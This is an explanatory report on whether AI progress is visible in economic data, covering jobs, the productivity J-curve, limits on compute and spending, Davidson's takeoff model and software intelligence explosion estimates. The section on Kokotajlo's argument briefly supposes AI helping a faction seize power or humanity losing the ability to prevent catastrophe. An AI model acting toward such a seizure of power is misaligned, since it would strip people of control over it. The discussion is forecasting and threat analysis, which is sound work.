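The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones since generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a fall. The comparison controls for changes that affect a whole firm, so a bad year at some employers cannot explain the fall. But other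 changes that hit junior programmers especially hard, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom after the pandemic, might explain it.

In a survey that Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published in early 2026, over 80% of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. These are opinions rather than measurements, and executives may not notice small changes, but they would probably notice if their firm were doing twice the work with the same staff.

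Carollo and colleagues likewise describe the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. They say this is to be expected, because most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### Why productivity can fall first

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required firms to spend years redesigning their work. Retraining staff and reorganising make firms more productive later, but official statistics count the hours spent on them and leave out most of the value those hours create.

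Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI for two years. The remaining staff become 10% more productive in the second year, and everyone is 20% more productive in the third, when the ten return to their old jobs. The last column values the ten workers' reorganisation work at what they would otherwise have produced.

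| Year | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Second | 99 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Third | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third in two years, though the firm never becomes less productive. There is some evidence of this pattern in real firms. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI, mostly before ChatGPT, tended to lose productivity at first and gain it later.

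The J-curve could hide a modest effect of AI on growth today, but not a very large one. For one percentage point of growth to be hidden, firms would have to move about 1% of all work into uncounted investment within a year. For 19% growth to look like 3%, they would have to move over 13% of all work in a single year, then a similar share of the remaining work the year after. No shift that large is happening, so the J-curve can't explain why measured growth would still look normal if AI were already transforming the whole economy.

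### Kokotajlo's argument that GDP is a poor warning sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, argues that GDP may give no warning even if it is measured perfectly. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. Advances in AI could cause both that loss and faster growth, but through different abilities and with different delays, so he sees no strong reason to expect the growth first.

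He gives several ways faster growth could come second. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to automate many jobs, so it has to be cheaper than the people who do them. An AI that helps a political faction take power could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Companies also need time to design products and build factories, while a coup or a war can be over sooner. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Or AI might improve research tools so quickly that much more dangerous systems exist by the time the first useful ones have spread through the economy.

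Kokotajlo gives the example of European colonialism. By 1700 European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start growing much faster until the 19th century. Someone watching only world output would have missed one of the largest transfers of power in history.

Christiano replied that growth was already unusual in the conquering countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, several times the world rate in earlier millennia. Kokotajlo accepted that the most advanced countries are a better guide than the world as a whole, and that his example was weaker than he had thought. He still expects the point of no return to come before growth accelerates. Christiano expects the opposite, partly because software companies can release AI products much faster than earlier industries could develop machines. He thinks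 this gives each generation of AI time to affect the economy before a much better one arrives.

That depends on how long each model generation lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI now release major models every few months, while the Danish study found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. For now, new models are arriving much faster than the economy absorbs them, which favours Kokotajlo's view.

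### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead take slow adoption as a sign that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that new AI methods can be invented very fast, but that developing useful products and getting them adopted is limited by how quickly people, firms and laws change.

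Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar changes, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argue that AI often has to learn from real-world use, which limits how fast developers can improve it. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years of cautious testing on roads.

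Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied later that year. They pointed out that people took up chatbots far faster than earlier technologies, often without their employer's permission, and that doctors and lawyers use them despite the risk of errors. They also argued that firms would need to reorganise much less for AI as capable as a skilled employee than for a motor, because the AI could learn their existing procedures and help them adopt it.

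In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others who expect a fast takeoff. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much more general systems exist, and that such systems would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed them soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether those systems are close, and less about the present.

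The growth, productivity and employment figures all fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But their explanation relies on customers being slow to change, and a frontier developer can use AI for its own research without waiting for customers. That research can still be delayed, but for reasons that have little to do with how quickly customers such as hospitals adopt AI.

### How little an AI boom adds at first

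Weak growth is good evidence against a takeoff in which AI gradually transforms the whole economy for many years before it far exceeds human abilities. If such a takeoff were due to finish this decade, world growth should already be well above 3%. Weak growth is much weaker evidence against rapid progress inside AI companies, because these companies are still tiny compared with the world economy.

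OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output. Their revenue has grown sixfold in a year, but the increase added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth, even if all of it was new output. Another sixfold increase, to about $650 billion by late 2027, would add about half a percentage point. The IMF has revised its forecasts by that much for reasons unrelated to AI. A third sixfold increase, to about $3.9 trillion by late 2028, would add nearly three percentage points and roughly double the growth rate.

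This simple calculation ignores the older products that AI replaces and any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. It also assumes that developers can get enough chips, which would be very difficult. But it shows that AI revenue could keep growing at its current rate for another year before it was clearly visible in world GDP.

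## How long can compute and spending keep growing at these rates?

Leading AI developers can probably keep increasing their computing power at recent rates until about 2028 or 2029. Their computing power has grown faster than the rest of the industry's because they have taken a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of those chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Quadrupling that supply every year would soon cost more than the world could pay, unless AI had already made the world much richer.

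### Taking a larger share of the chips

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Epoch AI's September estimates for them total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used about half.

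OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and both rates continue. Their share then rises by a third each year (4/3), so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. But the computing power of new chips sold is now growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the world total grew at that rate too, the two companies' share would rise by 60% a year (4/2.5):

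| Years from the start | Share if world compute grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | |

If supply grew at the slower rate, the two companies would need every chip in the world after about 3.4 years, or by spring 2029 counting from the end of 2025. If all five developers grew fourfold a year from a combined share of 38%, they would need every chip by early 2028.

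Growth would slow before then, because other companies hold long contracts for many of the chips. Competition for them has already raised prices. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. That deal moved chips from one leading developer to another, so it did not raise the five developers' combined share.

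### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leaders' share stops rising, their computing power can quadruple each year only if the world's total does too. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.49 a year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Epoch puts AI capex at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The table compares 2.7-fold annual growth with the hyperscalers' recent rate of 70% a year and with the analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

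| Year | Spending needed for 4× compute growth | Spending at 70% growth | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

If world output is about $115 trillion a year, the cost on the first path rises from under 1% of output in 2027 to 17% in 2030. The world now invests about a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories, so AI would take roughly two-thirds of all investment. The cost in 2030 would be between $14 trillion and $25 trillion, depending on how quickly chips improve within the range Epoch considers plausible, 1.36 to 1.66 times a year.

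Spending growth of 70% a year would be easier to sustain, but the computing power that companies buy would then grow only about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). This matches the current growth in chip sales. Even at that rate, AI spending would reach about 4% of world output by 2030.

The analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. After that, the amount of compute bought each year would grow only through better chips. However, their forecasts have been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

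### Electricity and construction

Electricity limits growth too. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 154 gigawatts at the end of 2029. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports a projection of only 100 gigawatts for all AI computing worldwide in 2030. OpenAI itself expects slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that number were 12, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year.

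Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. Utilities can take years to build transmission lines and connect new customers, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) puts the wait for new grid infrastructure at five to 15 years, compared with one to three years to build a data centre.

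*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. Technology companies are turning to their own gas plants in response, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. They still face the shortages of equipment and skilled workers and the local opposition described in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

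These problems may delay many projects without stopping the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that companies can probably find enough power for runs of about 10 gigawatts.

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites now under construction show much of what will be available in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the largest would have about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but the largest that Epoch expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. This is only a weak sign of a slowdown, because Epoch may not know about every site and developers can train one model across several data centres.

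Projects also take longer as they get bigger. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, while a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Epoch calculated that if investors want to see a return on one project before they fund the next, the accumulated delays would postpone a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

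That slowdown has not appeared yet. Epoch's calculation assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Investors are paying for larger projects before earlier ones have earned their money back. Some builders are also much faster than average, such as xAI, which finished Colossus 1 in 122 days.

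### Packaging and memory

In an AI chip, advanced packaging joins logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of CoWoS, the main kind of advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 12% of the most advanced logic production. They can get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they can get much more memory and packaging only if suppliers expand.

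TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is expanding its packaging capacity quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts that capacity at 130,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) bases its 2027 figure of at least 200,000 on market rumours.

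If these figures are right and refer to the end of each year, TSMC's packaging capacity will grow by 54% in 2027 and 30% in 2028. Chips have become about 1.41 times as fast each year. If the number of chips per wafer stays the same, the computing power that TSMC can package will grow 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold in 2028, less than the current 2.5-fold growth in sales. Other packaging companies and faster improvements in chips could help fill the gap.

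TSMC can add packaging capacity fairly quickly, because the equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, but a new chip factory takes three to five years. TSMC also has reason to be cautious, since a fall in demand would leave it with idle factories. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, less than a tenth of what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend.

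Memory may be the bigger problem. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and memory prices have since risen steeply. If these higher prices cancelled out the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, spending would have to grow fourfold for computing power to grow fourfold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more optimistic estimate for the largest training runs. It says chip production could support runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, whereas current growth would require only 10,000 times. But the fivefold annual growth Epoch measures would multiply compute about 78,000-fold in seven years, which is much closer to the limit on chip production.

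### How long a training run can last

Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue for long, because a developer that starts too early has to use older chips and algorithms for the whole run.

Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and that better chips and algorithms together multiply what a day of training achieves by G each year. A run that lasts L years then produces effective compute proportional to L × G^(−L). This is highest when

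L = 1 / ln G

Epoch assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as cost-effective. G, their combined yearly improvement, is therefore about 4.05, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. On current trends, runs will reach that length in 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Faster progress in algorithms makes long runs less worthwhile, so if algorithms improve tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, the best length is only 4.6 months.

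Competition or slower progress could change the limit on training length. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029. It estimates that training compute would then grow about 3.2 times a year instead of 4.8. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but they would then sooner reach the largest share of the world's chips they can take.

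### Why progress would slow rather than stop

If spending stopped growing, the world's installed compute would still grow, because companies would buy new chips every year and keep most of the old ones running. Suppose purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year until 2027, spending then stays flat, and each chip lasts five years. Installed compute would grow 1.9-fold in 2028 and nearly eightfold in the four years to the end of 2031. If purchases instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, installed compute would grow 39-fold over the same four years. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

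Algorithms would also keep improving, though perhaps more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which progress in algorithms depends entirely on the compute available for experiments. If training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon follows a simple rule:

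growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant, and both growth rates are measured on a log scale. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its growth rate halves, so time horizons take twice as long to double. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and his colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models within each family used nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

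When applied to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, which slows around 2028, the model projects that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It projects 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the simple trend does.

These dates are already outdated, because Whitfill and his colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months and horizons have since grown much faster. The growth of training compute has not increased similarly. A single fixed value of c can't easily explain this difference, so compute is probably not the only important input. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because it assumes that researchers' labour, human or AI, plays no role in progress.

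### A one-time rise in spending

AI budgets could grow quickly because they started out tiny. An industry that spends 0.01% of world output can increase its spending a hundredfold and still take only 1%. AI capital spending is now close to 1% of world output, so it can't grow a hundredfold again unless the economy becomes much larger. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and much of that rise in spending can't be repeated.

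If performance per dollar were the only thing still improving, training compute would take 5.8 years to grow tenfold instead of 1.4. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. In his reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano suggested that transformative AI might arrive after investment growth had slowed, which would make takeoff more gradual.

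Anyone who extends today's trends well into the 2030s is therefore likely to predict too much progress. But the same argument makes the next few years more important. Three more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 125, whereas the same increase would take about 12 years at 1.49-fold annual growth. If some unknown amount of compute is enough for AI to automate AI research, developers are about four times as likely to reach it in a year of fast growth as in a year of slow growth. If they don't reach it before spending levels off, they may have to wait much longer.

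AI could prevent the slowdown by making the world richer. World output would have to be about $390 trillion, more than three times what it is today, for $19 trillion of annual spending to be only 5% of it. AI could also improve its own algorithms fast enough to need less new hardware.

### Could revenue pay for it?

People who expect spending to keep growing can point out that AI revenue is rising faster than the required spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, six times as much as a year earlier. If that revenue quadrupled each year, it would reach $1.7 trillion in late 2028 and $6.9 trillion in late 2029, close to the $7.2 trillion of spending needed that year. If it tripled each year instead, it would reach $2.9 trillion in late 2029, so a modest slowdown in growth would leave a gap of about $4.3 trillion.

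Investors have been willing to fund compute before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of loans for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion pays for data centres. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, did not guarantee $4.5 billion of the chip debt. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on that part, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part.

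Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to use similar deals to support over 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028. At about $45 billion per gigawatt, the price Anthropic's lenders financed, 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $900 billion. That amount would cover much of the spending needed to sustain 70% growth. But fourfold growth in computing power would require $3.7 trillion across 2027 and 2028. Most of the loans so far have also depended on guarantees from Broadcom or Google.

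Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also argues that investment, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. The largest training runs could keep growing exponentially even if total computing power grew more slowly. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, so a developer can enlarge them by taking chips from experiments or from serving customers, though it can't keep increasing their share indefinitely.

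Investment could also speed up. In the same reply, Christiano noted that running more copies of an AI becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, so companies may want to invest faster as they approach transformative AI. That is a good reason not to treat 2029 as a fixed deadline. But customers would have to pay several trillion dollars a year for AI by then, so this argument holds only if AI is already transforming the economy.

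## Do these trends imply a fast takeoff?

Growth in computing power and better algorithms could produce a takeoff lasting a few years even if AI did none of the research, but only if the remaining gap is about as small as Tom Davidson guessed in 2023. A takeoff of a year or less would require either a much smaller gap or AI that speeds up its own development. Several well-known forecasters moved towards the view that AI will speed up its own development in November 2026, mainly because of evidence about AI research rather than capital spending or user numbers.

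### Davidson's model

In a model built for Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes a takeoff in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance is the factor by which effective compute must grow to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from ten to 100 million plausible.

He called the evidence for this guess weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he thought two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggested a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested a factor of only about 100.

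The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected this to grow about fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold once developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. At an average of 3.2-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

Davidson then added the effect of AI on research. If AI does half of all research tasks, researchers can spend all their time on the other half, so output at least doubles. If AI also does far more of its half than people did, output can rise further, but the tasks left to people limit the increase to eightfold. By his best guess, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks.

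| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no automation | 12 years |
| Full model with automation | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The full model without automation is slower than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. In the varied runs, the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

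The result also depends on how much compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. If AI needs less, today's models are closer to the requirement, which limits how much more compute AI could need after the 20% mark. Developers would also reach that mark while using only a small share of the world's chips, so they could get much of the remaining compute by using more chips. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25%, but said it would be about 40% if his median requirement were 10³¹ FLOP.

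### The same distance at today's speed

Effective compute now seems to be growing much faster than Davidson expected. The table shows how long a 10,000-fold increase would take with no help from AI. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year. The second assumes that spending stays flat and compute grows only because chips get cheaper.

| Growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
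|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.49× a year | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |

All these times halve if the true distance is 100-fold and double if it is 100 million-fold. The comparison with Davidson is also rough, because he deliberately assumed slow progress in algorithms, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, while some of today's higher estimates include gains from better data.

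It is not clear whether AI has reached the 20% mark. Davidson's best guess was that reaching it would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's training run probably used between 9 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, even the higher figure is equivalent to only 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about a fortieth of Davidson's estimate. If they have improved tenfold a year, even the lower figure is equivalent to 9 × 10³² FLOP, and AI has passed the mark.

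The second answer is hard to believe. AI at the 20% mark could easily add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and OpenAI and Anthropic together earn only about 1% of that. Slow adoption could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Davidson's model also leaves out training data, delays in putting new models to use, and some kinds of sudden breakthrough. His three-year estimate only runs to about human-level AI. He expected AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything to follow in less than a year, because human-level AI would multiply research on software more than tenfold.

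### The software intelligence explosion

Suppose AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But good ideas also become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

For software to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do the work, so it takes

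2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When r is 2, any number of doublings fits into 41 months. When r is 0.5, progress slows, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. The value of r could also fall as algorithms approach their limits.

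### What is r?

Davidson's 2023 model used a value of 1.25. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have since made central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan's group, which includes Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates that at these values progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

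The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 matters a great deal. If software efficiency is improving by a factor of G a year when full automation begins, the time until it improves ten times as fast is

years = 0.9 / ((1 − 1/r) × ln G)

| r | Software improves 3× a year at the start | Software improves 10× a year at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

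Partial automation would probably have sped up research before then, so the starting pace could be higher than today's.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the rate at which algorithms improve by the rate at which research effort grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects data showing that staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. Assuming research effort grew threefold a year, r is 1 if algorithms improved threefold (ln 3 / ln 3) and 2.1 if they improved tenfold (ln 10 / ln 3). Experts disagree about how fast algorithms improved, so r could be anywhere from the borderline of 1 to well above it.

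Cunningham and his co-authors also ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the ECI to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. With the index rising 14 points a year, that means AI is multiplying research productivity by about 3.3 each year, while a self-sustaining acceleration would require multiplying it by about 7.1.

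That estimate dates from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and relies on engineers' reports of their own uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been growing, so they don't rule out AI crossing the threshold soon.

How AI improves matters while people still do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, separately from capability gains, which let AI do tasks that only people could do before. If an AI can't choose a good research question, people still have to do that task, even with a million copies of the AI running. The model covers only the replacement of human thinking and leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

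### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research also needs chips for experiments. If a developer has enough chips for ten large experiments a year, a million AI researchers may choose better experiments, but they still can't run more than ten.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases but experiment compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

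| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can pass.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so an explosion could happen on fixed hardware. The second assumed that experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and its estimate of σ was close to zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. The data on research compute and wages were too poor to show which model was right.

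There is evidence both that developers can learn a lot from small, cheap experiments and that such experiments can mislead them. Developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. But the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, so a test that was too small would have undervalued one of the most important ideas in the field.

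Defenders of the idea of a software intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that better algorithms have already made both training runs and experiments more efficient. If software doubles in efficiency, a developer can train a model of the same ability with half the chips. This helps researchers only if they can learn what they need from a model of the same ability, and not if the experiment has to use as many FLOP as before.

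AI systems that do research might also waste fewer experiments than human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. If half of all experiments fail for reasons a better researcher could have foreseen, avoiding those failures would double the number of useful experiments. But that gain could happen only once, because there would then be no foreseeable failures left to avoid.

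According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This gives some support to the case for an intelligence explosion but does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic's computing power has been growing quickly. If limited computing power were holding back experiments, this would be much easier to see at a company whose researchers became more productive while its supply of chips stayed the same.

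### Training time and narrow progress

Long training runs can also slow the loop. Frontier runs can take three months or more, but when r is 2, each doubling from the sixth onwards takes less than three months. Developers could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after pre-training, or by using algorithms that shorten the run. Nobody has direct evidence on how much these methods can help.

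Progress might also speed up only briefly. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors call such a brief speedup a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

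AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at work that needs slow feedback from the real world, such as biology. A software intelligence explosion would then produce a takeoff in mathematics and programming but not in most other fields, at least at first. This is a serious possibility because METR found a gap between AI performance on tasks a computer can score and on tasks that need judgment.

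### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually useful as a test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress by the end of 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

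| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A developer worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| AI's uplift to software research | Behind the forecast |
| Growth in compute | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume the same pace continues. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff, and in February their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

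The authors graded their own work, and the grade depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. They also found that METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of their intended forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they published, which contained an error.

In 2025, revenue was higher than the scenario projected, but AI contributed less to research. Someone looking only at revenue would have thought a takeoff was on schedule.

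### The forecasts of November 2026

By November the AI Futures Project thought that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. This is compatible with the 75% grade because that grade averages many quantities and the new comparison uses only one.

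The team now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Only three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The team's members also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

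They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
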